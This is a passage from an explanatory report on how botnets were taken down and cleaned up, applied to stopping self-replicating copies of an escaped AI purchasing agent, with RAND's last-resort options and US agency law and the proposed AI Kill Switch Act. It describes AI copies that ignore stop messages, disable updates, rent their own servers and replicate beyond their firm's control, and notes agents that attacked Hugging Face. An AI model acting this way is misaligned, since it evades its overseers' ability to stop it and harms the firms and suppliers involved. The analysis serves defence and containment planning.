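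The bots were still running. A week later, FireEye (2008), a security company, counted more than 450,000 network addresses trying to reach the dead servers of one of the six, Srizbi. Addresses are a poor count of machines, because internet providers reassign them. In *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009) estimated Srizbi's size from the overlap between bots that sent mail to an American university and bots that sent mail to a company in Tokyo. If *N*(*A*) bots reach one site, *N*(*B*) reach the other and *N*(*A*,*B*) reach both, the total is about

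*N*(*A*) × *N*(*B*) / *N*(*A*,*B*).

For example, 100,000 machines at one site, 160,000 at the other and 64,000 at both would give an estimate of 250,000. Mori and colleagues' estimates for April 2008 ranged from 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day. The method assumes that bots choose their targets independently, so it would not work for agents that seek out particular suppliers.

The drop in spam didn't last. Within weeks, spam had doubled from its late-November level, though it was still only about 40% of its September level, according to eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*. By April 2009 it had almost fully recovered at one site that Mori and colleagues monitored, but at the Tokyo company it had stayed at about half its peak for more than four months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) also found that spam returned to its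 earlier volume.

Srizbi itself recovered much less. Its share of the Tokyo company's spam fell from 30–45% to 2–8%, and Mori and colleagues suspect that the spammers had switched to other botnets. The shutdown therefore did lasting damage to Srizbi but hurt the spam business only temporarily.

### A set of domains

Waledac was a spam botnet that used domains, ordinary servers and connections between infected machines. On 22 February 2010, at Microsoft's request, a US federal judge ordered 277 Waledac domains cut off (Prince, 2010, *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court*). The operators had no advance notice, so they couldn't move the botnet first. Microsoft's partners also disrupted the peer connections and had servers shut down (The Register, 2010).

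The Waledac takedown worked well. The botnet had sent more than 651 million messages to Hotmail accounts in 19 days of December, but after the takedown, test machines infected only with Waledac stopped sending spam. iTnews' *Waledac takedown severed 100,00 computers from network* reported that almost 100,000 machines were cut off. Six months later, Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reported that communications within the botnet were still down and that there had been no new infections. The court later gave Microsoft permanent ownership of 276 of the original 277 domains, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft scores legal victory against massive botnet*.

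The program was still on many computers. Microsoft counted just over 58,000 infected addresses at the end of August, down from nearly 64,000 in late July.

Similar botnets continued to appear. In March 2012, several security companies were trying to disrupt a peer-to-peer botnet that *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012) calls Waledac/Kelihos. Bambenek, in *Takedowns Case studies and what we all could be doing better*, counts about four attempts to take down Kelihos and thinks none lasted more than a few days.

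### Domains generated by a formula

An operator who expects to lose domains can give the bots a formula that generates a new list of domain names every day. The operator runs the same formula and registers one or two of the names, and the bots try the names on the list until one responds.

After McColo went offline, FireEye's researchers worked out the Srizbi botnet's formula for generating domain names and registered the domains before the operators could. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reports that the researchers gave up after a few weeks because they could no longer afford the registrations. The operators then set up new servers, mostly in Estonia, and for about 13 hours some 100,000 infected machines could have connected to them. Some bots received new templates for Russian spam before defenders got the Estonian servers disconnected.

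Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, tested this defence on a much larger scale. Its early versions generated 250 domains a day. At first, a small company called Support Intelligence registered 500 Conficker domains a day at its own expense (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). The joint effort that became the Conficker Working Group began to form in February 2009. It included researchers, Microsoft, the registries that run domain endings such as .com, and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

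The worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domains a day from 1 April. Piscitello counts 110 domain endings among them, while the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, counts more than 116. The working group had less than three weeks to get over 100 countries to cooperate, and some national registries refused to block names without a court order.

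A botnet operator can counter domain blocking by generating more domains. If defenders miss one domain in a thousand, they leave one open every four days when the botnet generates 250 a day, but 50 open every day when it generates 50,000. Piscitello concludes that blocking registrations "does not scale".

The group's members told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was preventing the author from gaining control of the botnet. But nearly a million machines had received the new version despite the blocking, and that version could also pass files directly between infected machines, which no registry could prevent. Members considered their biggest failure to be the millions of computers still infected. Bambenek later put the number at about 600,000.

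Defenders could block commands from Conficker's author, but they couldn't send the bots a command to stop, because Conficker accepted only code signed with the author's private key.

### Connections between infected machines

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers by 2014. The machines relayed instructions and stolen data for one another, so there was no central server to shut down. If a bot lost contact with its peers, it used a formula that generated 1,000 domains a week.

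In June 2014 the FBI and its foreign partners attacked both channels at the same time. Researchers got the bots to accept the defenders' machines as peers, while the authorities seized servers and redirected or blocked the fallback domains. In July the US Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the defenders' substitute server, and that the number of infected machines had fallen by 31%. The original network didn't recover, but in the same week as the Justice Department's report, the security company Malcovery found a new version that had dropped the peer network and relied on generated domains.

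In *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown*, Andriesse warns that a botnet can quickly reappear if defenders leave the malware that installs it in place. He names Sality as one installer that is hard to remove. Sality bots request web addresses from their neighbours, and each bot scores its neighbours, raising a neighbour's score after a valid response and lowering it after an invalid one. This scoring makes it harder for defenders to introduce false peers.

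The Sality botnet lasted 23 years, which Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes to its peer-to-peer design. It included more than 15,000 machines, according to Markovic (2026) in *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet's 23-year run*. American and Eastern European authorities and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it around the start of September 2026. They targeted both the peer network and its supporting domains, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*. Kitson (2026), in *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*, reports that US agencies seized the American domains. It is too early to know whether the botnet will return.

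### Addresses on a blockchain

The Glupteba botnet had infected about a million Windows computers when Google acted against it in December 2021. Its bots normally reached their command servers through ordinary domains. If those failed, the bots looked in the Bitcoin ledger, where the operators had left the encrypted address of a new server in an entry that nobody could delete.

Google and several hosting companies took down the servers that the Glupteba botnet was then using, and Google sued two alleged operators. Google later reported that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%. But Nozomi Networks, a security company, found that a new Glupteba campaign had begun in June 2022, six months after the takedown.

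Defenders can still cut a command channel that publishes its server's address on a permanent ledger, because the address is useful only while the server works. The ledger is also public, so defenders who know which entries the bots read can find each new server as soon as the bots do. They have to keep taking servers down for as long as the operators replace them.

### The 2026 action against Aisuru and Kimwolf

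On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and routers. The operators rented the botnets to other criminals, who used them to flood websites with traffic. Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands.

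US investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the botnets' operators and infrastructure. About twenty companies helped, including cloud providers, security firms and PayPal. The US Justice Department announced the operation the same day, too soon to measure how much attacks had fallen.

The devices remain attractive to other operators. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that on 2 January the security company Synthient published the weakness that had let Kimwolf spread rapidly. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several newer botnets had since copied its method and were competing for the same devices.

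### Why some takedowns held

Speed mattered because operators used any gap to set up a replacement. In 2009 FireEye attacked another spam botnet, Mega-D (also called Ozdok). A contemporary account reposted by hpHosts (2009) describes researchers working on all its fallback channels at once so that the operators couldn't react. All the major command servers were down by the next day. But with Srizbi, defenders stopped blocking the fallback domains while the operators could still open new servers.

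To cut every channel at once, defenders need to know what the bots will try next. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) tested this by running malware samples in a controlled environment and making their usual domains or servers appear to be gone. They then repeated the test for twice as long. If a sample tried the same few addresses in both runs, it had a fixed list. If it tried many more in the longer run, it probably had a formula for generating addresses or a peer network. Their rules classified 97% of 595 samples correctly, though they had developed the rules on those same samples.

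Nadji and colleagues applied the system to 45 active botnets and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by acting against domains alone. The elaborate fallbacks of Conficker and GameOver Zeus were exceptions, at least in 2013.

In the 2011 takedown of the Kelihos botnet, traffic to the targeted domains stopped the same day. But the malware already contained a peer-to-peer backup, which may have helped the botnet return. In a 2012 operation against 3322.org, a service many criminals used for their domains, Microsoft missed much of the related infrastructure. Domains linked to known malware received about 14 times as many successful lookups a day as the domains Microsoft had redirected to its sinkhole.

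More complicated channels require cooperation from more people. Two companies could disconnect McColo, but dealing with Conficker's domains involved registries all over the world. One uncooperative participant can undo much of the work. Nadji and colleagues recount that the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a registrar to give them back control of their domains. Defenders can also interfere with each other, as when Microsoft's 2012 takedown of a Zeus botnet disrupted another group's sinkhole.

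### When an agent has a channel worth cutting

Most bots sit idle after a takedown because they no longer receive instructions. Waledac's bots stopped sending spam, and Srizbi's kept trying to contact servers that no longer responded. But a bot can still do anything its code can do without an operator. Conficker, for example, could keep infecting new computers after defenders blocked its domains.

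An agent with its own model and goal can do much more without an operator than a bot in a botnet can. The purchasing agent's copy has both, so it can keep working without further instructions, and the firm has no command channel to cut.

Other agents do depend on something they share:

| What the agents share | What happens when someone cuts it |
|---|---|
| A hosted model | They can't choose further actions unless they have another model |
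| A powerful machine that runs the model for weaker ones | The weaker machines lose the model, but the powerful one can continue |
| A shared memory or message board | They lose each other's findings, but each can carry on alone |
| A service that assigns tasks | They may stop after their current task or find something else to do |

A hosted model is the most useful of these to cut off. In one respect it is also easier to cut off than McColo was, because a model provider has more reason to cooperate. The GLM-5.2 server in Zhou and Freeman's network experiment would have been a similar target.

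Cutting off a message board that agents share does less than cutting a botnet's command channel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries on a message board, so losing it would have slowed them down, but an agent that already had a working credential could still have used that credential. Cutting off the board is worthwhile when each agent holds only part of what the group needs.

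Bailey expects a kind of AI worm whose small programs take instructions from elsewhere. The record of botnet takedowns would apply almost directly to such a worm, including the risk that its operators have prepared a fallback.

A sinkhole could help even against a single copy. Suppose the purchasing agent's copy still contacted the firm's task server for its shopping list. The firm controls that domain, so it could redirect the traffic without a registrar's help. The connection would normally reveal which provider hosted the copy, so it might be better to watch the channel briefly before closing it, as long as suppliers were already refusing the copy's orders. The firm could also send the copy a signed command to stop, which Conficker's opponents couldn't do, but this would work only if the copy still obeyed the firm.

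Finding an agent's fallbacks in advance is harder than finding a bot's. Nadji and colleagues' tests work because conventional malware follows a plan in its code, so running it again reveals the same plan. When its model stops responding, an agent might wait in one test and look for another provider in the next. Repeated tests could show which responses are common, but couldn't rule out one that never came up. The firm can at least check the original agent's settings for any backup provider a developer has configured.

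Arrests may also achieve less against AI agents than against botnets. A botnet that has lost its command channel usually needs its operators to build a new one, so it makes sense to pursue the operators while cutting the channel, as Canada and Germany did in March 2026. Arresting the person who released an AI agent won't stop it if it can pay for its own server and choose its own actions.

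## Removing the copies that remain

A takedown cuts off a botnet's operators but leaves their program on the infected machines. Six years after defenders took over Conficker's domains, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million computers still infected. Such machines are often open to other attackers too. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 15% of the network addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also showed up as infected with Conficker. (Addresses change hands, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%.)

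To clean the machines, defenders can send a command through the captured channel, internet providers can quarantine infected customers, or owners can repair their devices.

### Commands sent through the captured channel

Many bots can update or remove themselves on command. Whoever captures the command channel may be able to use this, and police have done so on a large scale at least three times:

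| Botnet | Infected machines | What the command did | Did the operators return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, April 2011 | More than 2 million over its lifetime | Stopped the program until the next restart; later removed it from about 19,000 machines | Not as far as is known |
| Emotet, January 2021 | About 1.6 million in the preceding ten months | Installed a police version that deleted itself on 25 April | Yes, in November 2021 |
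| Qakbot, August 2023 | More than 700,000 | Stopped the program and detached the machine from the botnet | Yes, on a small scale, by December 2023 |

US authorities replaced the Coreflood botnet's servers with one of their own, which sent American bots a command to stop. The program restarted whenever its computer did, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Requests from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000 in less than two weeks. This drop overstates how many machines were cleaned, because a stopped bot sends no requests but is still installed. The FBI removed the program only from computers whose owners had agreed. Stopping the bots was still useful, because the operators could no longer change the program to evade anti-virus software.

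German police prepared the replacement for Emotet and set it to delete itself about three months later. In the meantime, administrators could look for other malware that Emotet had installed, which the deletion wouldn't remove. Clearing the old network didn't stop the operators from building another. They returned that November with the help of another botnet, TrickBot, which installed a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled.

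The FBI's uninstaller for Qakbot also left other malware in place. Within four months, Microsoft saw a new version of Qakbot arriving in phishing emails.

These commands cleaned machines well and required at most the owners' consent. But the operators were still free and could rebuild what had been removed. An agent that chooses its own actions has no operator to rebuild it, so removing every copy could be enough to stop it. If any copy survives, though, it might do the rebuilding itself.

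### Why an agent copy need not obey

A bot carries out any command that arrives through the right channel in the right form. It can't reason about why its operator would want it deleted. Operators can add a check, as Conficker's author did by requiring a signature, but the bot still carries out any command that passes it.

The purchasing agent's copy may have no uninstall command. If its developer built one into the ordinary software around the model, and the copy kept that software, a signed command from the firm would work regardless of the model's output. Otherwise, the model would receive the firm's message as ordinary text. It might comply, since developers train models to follow instructions, but the firm couldn't rely on that. Copies may also run different models or have different tasks in progress, so a message that stops one may not stop another.

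It would be better to remove the copy without needing its help. Microsoft distributes a malware removal tool through Windows updates, and Asghari and colleagues consider automatic updates and unattended clean-up among the strongest tools available. Neither requires the malware to cooperate or the owner to notice anything.

Using this against agents presents two difficulties. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch off Windows updates, as Conficker did on the machines it infected. The removal tool also has to recognise its target. Anti-virus companies could describe Conficker's handful of versions exactly, but an agent's copy might consist of a few text files, an open-source program and a public language model, all of which the owner of another machine may have installed on purpose. Deleting every such installation would do a lot of damage, so the tool would need other evidence,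 such as the firm's stolen signing key among the files.

### Quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider can trace an infected device's address to a customer and restrict that customer's connection. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this with a European provider that had several million customers. The test dealt with Mirai, malware that hijacks household devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers.

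The provider's quarantine blocked everything except 41 approved websites. A customer who tried to open any other page saw a notice about the infection, with instructions for removing it. The researchers randomly assigned infected customers to this quarantine, to an email with the same information, or to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days:

| Group | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
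|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

The often-quoted 92% is therefore correct, but most of those devices would probably have been clean after two weeks anyway. Quarantine reduced the share still infected from 26% to 8%, and most of that reduction came within days. The groups were small, so the true gap between quarantine and no notice could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points. Email made no detectable difference.

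An infected device can show no sign of infection for a few days, so Çetin and colleagues watched for another 21 days and counted a device as still infected if it reappeared. Some of those devices had probably been cleaned and then infected again, in which case the study undercounts successful cleanups.

Devices in the control group recovered so often partly because Mirai normally exists only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. In the same provider's business network, where devices are more likely to stay on, only 58% of those without a notice were clean after 14 days. A copied agent would probably be harder to remove by accident, because its model is a large file that has to sit in permanent storage, and anyone who sets up a server can have its programs start again after a restart.

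Restarting also doesn't explain why the devices stayed clean. When the researchers restarted vulnerable devices in their laboratory and reconnected them, most caught Mirai again within an hour, one of them in under two minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only 5 had another infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues looked for an explanation and say they have no good one. Without one, it is hard to know whether the low reinfection rate would carry over to other malware, let alone to agents.

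Quarantine is useful against an agent because it contains a copy before anyone has removed it. A copy with its own model can keep running, but it can't place orders, rent servers or reach new machines through the quarantined connection. The provider in the study would have to change some details to quarantine agents. Its approved websites included webmail and online banking, which is harmless with Mirai because Mirai only attacks other devices, but a quarantined agent could keep emailing suppliers. Customers could also release themselves by filling in a web form on how they had fixed the problem, which an agent can do too. Releasing customers only after they talk to staff would be safer but more expensive.

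The larger problem is that an agent's copies may be outside the networks that home broadband providers control. Nearly 88% of the Mirai addresses that Çetin and colleagues observed belonged to home broadband networks, and only 0.2% to hosting companies. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* adds that many of the infected devices are the providers' own routers, which should make them easier to fix. An agent that needs a data-centre processor is more likely to be on a rented or company server. Home broadband providers could therefore help clean up a network of hijacked television boxes, but they couldn't remove the purchasing agent's copy.

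Providers have little reason to help even when they can. Quarantine takes up their staff's time and annoys their customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the botnet would have attacked. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and some who ran small businesses from home said they had lost money. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers responsible.

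### Repair by owners

Most owners who act on a warning have only a vague idea of what is wrong. The notice in the Mirai study couldn't identify which of a customer's devices was infected. About a third of quarantined customers reported running a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. In total, 51 customers mentioned a scanner, including 7 who had received only the email. Of these, 23 also mentioned disconnecting a device. About 90% of the 51 were clean within two weeks.

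Unplugging the device works for a camera, but a company is less likely to think of unplugging an accounting server with an agent on it, because it needs the server. If the copy itself rented the server, there is no innocent owner to repair it, and a warning to the account holder would go to the copy.

Without pressure from a provider, repair can take years. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole records for Conficker from February 2009 to September 2014. These data were unusually good for studying clean-up because the botnet's operators had abandoned it and were no longer replacing lost machines. The researchers counted infected addresses per hour in 62 countries, because counting over longer periods would have inflated the numbers in countries where addresses change every day. For each country, they then fitted a curve in which infections grow, level off and finally decline at a constant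 percentage rate.

In the median country, Conficker infections fell by 0.9% a week, or about 37% a year. The annual decline ranged from around 23% in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, infections take about a year and a half to halve, and a million infected machines would take nearly 30 years to fall to one. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were replacing their computers even later than other users of those versions.

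Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to pass infection data to internet providers and help owners clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast the Conficker worm declined. People involved in the German and Dutch centres said they had sent providers the Conficker data, but providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, the finding is better evidence about providers' motivation than about whether the method can work. Two North American providers that did notify their customers said that some repeatedly ignored the notices and others' machines were soon reinfected.

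Neutralised agents might remain in place, as some Conficker bots did. If a firm has revoked a copy's credentials and emptied its wallet, the company hosting it may see no urgency in removing it. But the copy might still be able to find other work, which Conficker's remaining bots could not do.

### The chance of missing one

When copies can copy themselves, the number left may matter more than the number removed. Removing 95% of them may therefore not be the great success it would be with a botnet.

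Suppose a search misses each copy with probability *q*, and that missing one copy doesn't affect the chance of missing another. The probability of removing all *n* copies is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the search misses 1% of copies and there are 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The search removes 297 copies on average, and in 19 cases out of 20 it leaves at least one. The result depends heavily on how many copies there are:

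| Copies | Search misses 10% | Search misses 1% | Search misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | Practically 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 5% |

For a 95% chance of removing all 300 copies, the search could miss only about one copy in 5,800. No clean-up described here came close to that. The firm in the purchasing example has a much better chance of removing every copy while there is only one, so it gains more from finding that copy a day earlier than from searching more thoroughly afterwards.

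In practice the misses would be related. If one hosting company refuses to cooperate, every copy on its servers survives. For the same average miss rate, related misses make complete removal more likely than the formula gives, but a failed removal leaves more copies behind.

A surviving copy may be unable to replicate because its machine can't reach any others or because it has no money. But if three copies survive and can still replicate, they need only seven doublings to exceed 300 again.

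### Removal against copying

Copies can also appear while the search is going on. If their number doubles every *T* days when nobody interferes, it grows at a rate of ln 2 / *T* a day, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If defenders remove copies at a rate of *μ* a day, the number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × e^((ln 2 / *T* − *μ*)*t*).

The number of copies falls only if the removal rate *μ* is greater than ln 2 / *T*, where *T* is the doubling time. This means the average copy must last less than about 1.44 doubling times.

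The Mirai quarantine left 8% of devices infected after 14 days. A constant removal rate that gives this result is −ln(0.08) / 14, or about 0.18 a day. It would shrink a population of copies only if doubling took longer than 0.69 / 0.18, which is about 3.8 days. The other clean-ups allow a similar calculation:

| Clean-up | Removal rate per day | Copies decline only if doubling takes longer than |
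|---|---|---|
| Mirai, with quarantine | 0.18 | 3.8 days |
| Mirai, with no notice | 0.096 | 7.2 days |
| Conficker, median country | 0.0013 | About 18 months |

Agents in tests have been faster than this. Each copy in Palisade's chain took less than an hour. If copies doubled at that pace, defenders would have to remove copies within about 80 minutes on average. Zhou and Freeman estimate that setting up a small model on slow household hardware would take 28 to 51 hours, which is also well under 3.8 days. Both comparisons assume that an agent always has another suitable machine to move to. That is doubtful, because suitable hardware is scarce and growth slows as it runs out.

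The 3.8 days also rest on three assumptions about removal:

- *The rate is constant.* It wasn't in the Mirai study. A constant rate of 0.18 would have cleaned 59% of the devices in five days, whereas quarantine cleaned 88%. Over the next nine days it cleaned only about two more of the 40. Quarantine therefore does better than the average against most copies and much worse against the few stubborn ones, which would have the most time to replicate.
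- *Defenders know about every copy.* The provider quarantined only customers who appeared in one daily report, and on a typical day that report listed about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see by other means. If the provider had quarantined a tenth of the infected customers and the rest had recovered at the rate of the control group, about 76% would have been clean after 14 days, hardly more than with no quarantine at all.
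- *Clean machines stay clean.* This was nearly true of Mirai, for reasons nobody understands. With an agent that keeps notes on how it got in, it may not be.

Defenders can also slow the agent's copying. If they repair the weakness on half the machines an agent would try, its copies will take roughly twice as long to double, and a removal rate that was too low may become high enough. Repairing machines the agent hasn't reached can therefore be as useful as removing its copies.

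### Last resorts

If the copies are doing serious harm and can't be removed fast enough, a government might consider attacking things that all of them need, such as electronics and the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three such measures. It assumes that an AI has spread or will soon spread worldwide and is about to cause a catastrophe, and it covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Nothing like this has happened, so the assessment relies on engineering estimates.

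| Measure | What it might do to the copies | Main harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics they run on | Loss of power, communications and computers, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Prevent them from spreading and coordinating | Disruption of finance, public safety and industrial systems |
| Software that hunts them or uses up their computing power | Remove or starve them | A second self-spreading program that people may not be able to control |

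A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse could therefore leave many of the copies intact while destroying the power grid that people would need in order to recover. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

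Vermeer doubts that one country could carry out the seemingly less drastic option of shutting down the internet. The internet has no central switch. The closest thing to one is the set of servers at the top of the domain name system, where 9 of the 12 operators are American. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other servers keep copies of the records, and software that already has the numerical addresses doesn't need the system at all. Cutting physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables might interrupt most traffic, though some would still get through by other routes.

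Vermeer points out that a shutdown would contain the copies but not remove them, and that people would then have to organise the removal without the internet. The shutdown would also disable most of the controls that work against individual agents. Issuers couldn't send revocations, software makers couldn't distribute removal tools, and any supplier still able to take orders would have to decide whether to trust credentials it couldn't check. A copy with its own model would still be running when the connections came back.

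The third measure is to release software against the copies. One kind would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power. Another would find the copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two measures but highly speculative. The second kind would need enough independence to defeat a capable opponent, which might make it hard for people to control. However, it could run on whole data centres, while the copies would have only the machines they had captured.

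A crude version of the hunting program appeared in August 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the vulnerability both had used. Welchia generated so much traffic searching for more machines that it disrupted networks. An agent would be much harder to remove than Blaster, and a program able to remove it could presumably do more accidental damage than Welchia did.

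All three measures also require a government to be sure what it is facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a scenario from its "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises in which participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this can take a while, since OpenAI needed four days to recognise its own agents after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

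Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, even for a government willing to accept enormous damage. He deliberately left out more local steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but says they would probably be better wherever someone can identify the targets. These local steps would also require many companies and governments to cooperate, so he recommends arranging that before a crisis.

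## Legal revocation, shutdown duties and court orders

A firm needs help from suppliers, cloud providers and internet companies to stop copies of an AI agent on other people's machines, and the law can compel some of them to help. The law also determines who pays when a supplier accepts an order that the firm no longer wanted.

### How a principal ends an agent's authority

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law. Under sections 3.06 to 3.11, a principal can withdraw an agent's *actual authority* at almost any time, even after promising not to. The withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Actual authority also ends if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer consent.

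*Apparent authority* can last longer. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone is acting for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose a firm dismisses its human purchasing manager at noon without telling anyone else. If the manager places an order with a regular supplier at 12:05, the firm probably has to pay, because the supplier had no reason to think anything had changed. Apparent authority ends only when the third party's belief stops being reasonable, so a firm that dismisses a buyer should tell its suppliers.

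### The order at 12:05

Suppose the purchasing agent's copy orders another forty printers at 12:05. Its token doesn't expire until 12:08, and the supplier checks only the token's signature and expiry time, so the order goes through.

The Restatement doesn't apply directly because it treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. Courts elsewhere have also refused to treat software as responsible for itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

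These rules make the firm answerable for the agent it deployed, but it didn't deploy the copy, and the law hasn't yet settled whether the firm must pay for the copy's orders. The copy is like the dismissed manager, whose orders the firm must pay for, in that it is the same program as the agent and uses the key that the firm gave suppliers as proof of its orders. But the firm never gave the copy any authority, and in that respect the copy is like a thief with the firm's order stamp. The firm usually doesn't pay for a thief's orders, because a forged order isn't the firm's act.

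Even a firm that wins the argument about the thief may have to pay if its own carelessness led the supplier to believe the order was genuine. The same is true if the firm knew that suppliers might be misled and did nothing reasonable to warn them. At noon the firm knows that it has withdrawn the agent's authority, so keeping quiet after that would be hard to defend. The supplier's position would probably depend on what had happened by 12:05:

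| What had happened | Supplier's claim against the firm |
|---|---|
| The firm had told the supplier to refuse the agent's orders | Weak, because the supplier had notice |
| The firm had told only the service that issues tokens, and the supplier normally relies on expiry times | Fairly strong |
| The supplier could have checked the token's status but skipped the check | Uncertain, and likely to depend on their contract |
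| The copy had emailed a clerk from an unknown address, without a signature | Weak, because nothing the firm did made the email look genuine |

By phoning each supplier at noon, the firm may therefore protect itself legally before its technical revocation has reached anyone's servers. The firm and its suppliers can also agree in advance by contract who is responsible, for instance by making the firm responsible for every order placed under its credentials until it reports them stolen.

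The firm can still lose a good defence if the printers arrive and its staff keep them, knowing what happened. A court may then find that the firm has *ratified* the order, meaning it has accepted the deal after the fact.

### Revocation by contract

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that existing login and communication standards can show that a service authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. It proposes a registry in which every agent belongs to an identified person or organisation. The agent's authority comes from a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with clauses that software can evaluate each time the agent acts. The instrument can also take account of the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.

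If all the agent's credentials derive from one instrument, the firm can invalidate them together by revoking the instrument. This resembles cutting an agent's entry in Zhu and Wang's ledger, but it has a legal effect as well as a technical one.

Revocation legally ends the agent's permission and, if suppliers have agreed to consult the registry, puts them on notice. A supplier that skipped the check would find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. At the technical level, revocation causes verifiers to refuse the agent's requests.

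An agent can lose its legal authority but keep its technical access, or the reverse. If a gateway never receives the revocation, it may carry out an order that the agent had no legal authority to place. If a supplier's system rejects the agent's token but nobody has told the sales staff, a clerk may still reasonably accept an order from the agent by email.

The purchasing agent's copy would have no registration of its own, so suppliers in the scheme could refuse it unless it could pass as the registered original. The copy could still deal with participants outside the framework, whom *Law at the Speed of AI* lists among the design's limits.

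*Delegation Rights* suggests that an online platform shouldn't be able to refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. This protection would not cover an agent that keeps working after its user has revoked its authority, so a platform could lawfully refuse to serve a copy that is still running after revocation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Contracts bind only those who sign them, but a statute can require AI developers to be able to stop their models even if no customer asks for that ability. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress that would require this, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

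The Act would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer access to such a system, for instance as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to:

- stop the model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
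- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The department could also order a company to take these steps after a "covered incident". The bill's definition would include ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It would also include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended, even if the system harms no one. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as a response to catastrophic harm, which is only part of that definition.

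The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had finished. The department would then check the result through an audit, an inspection or the system's records. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order.

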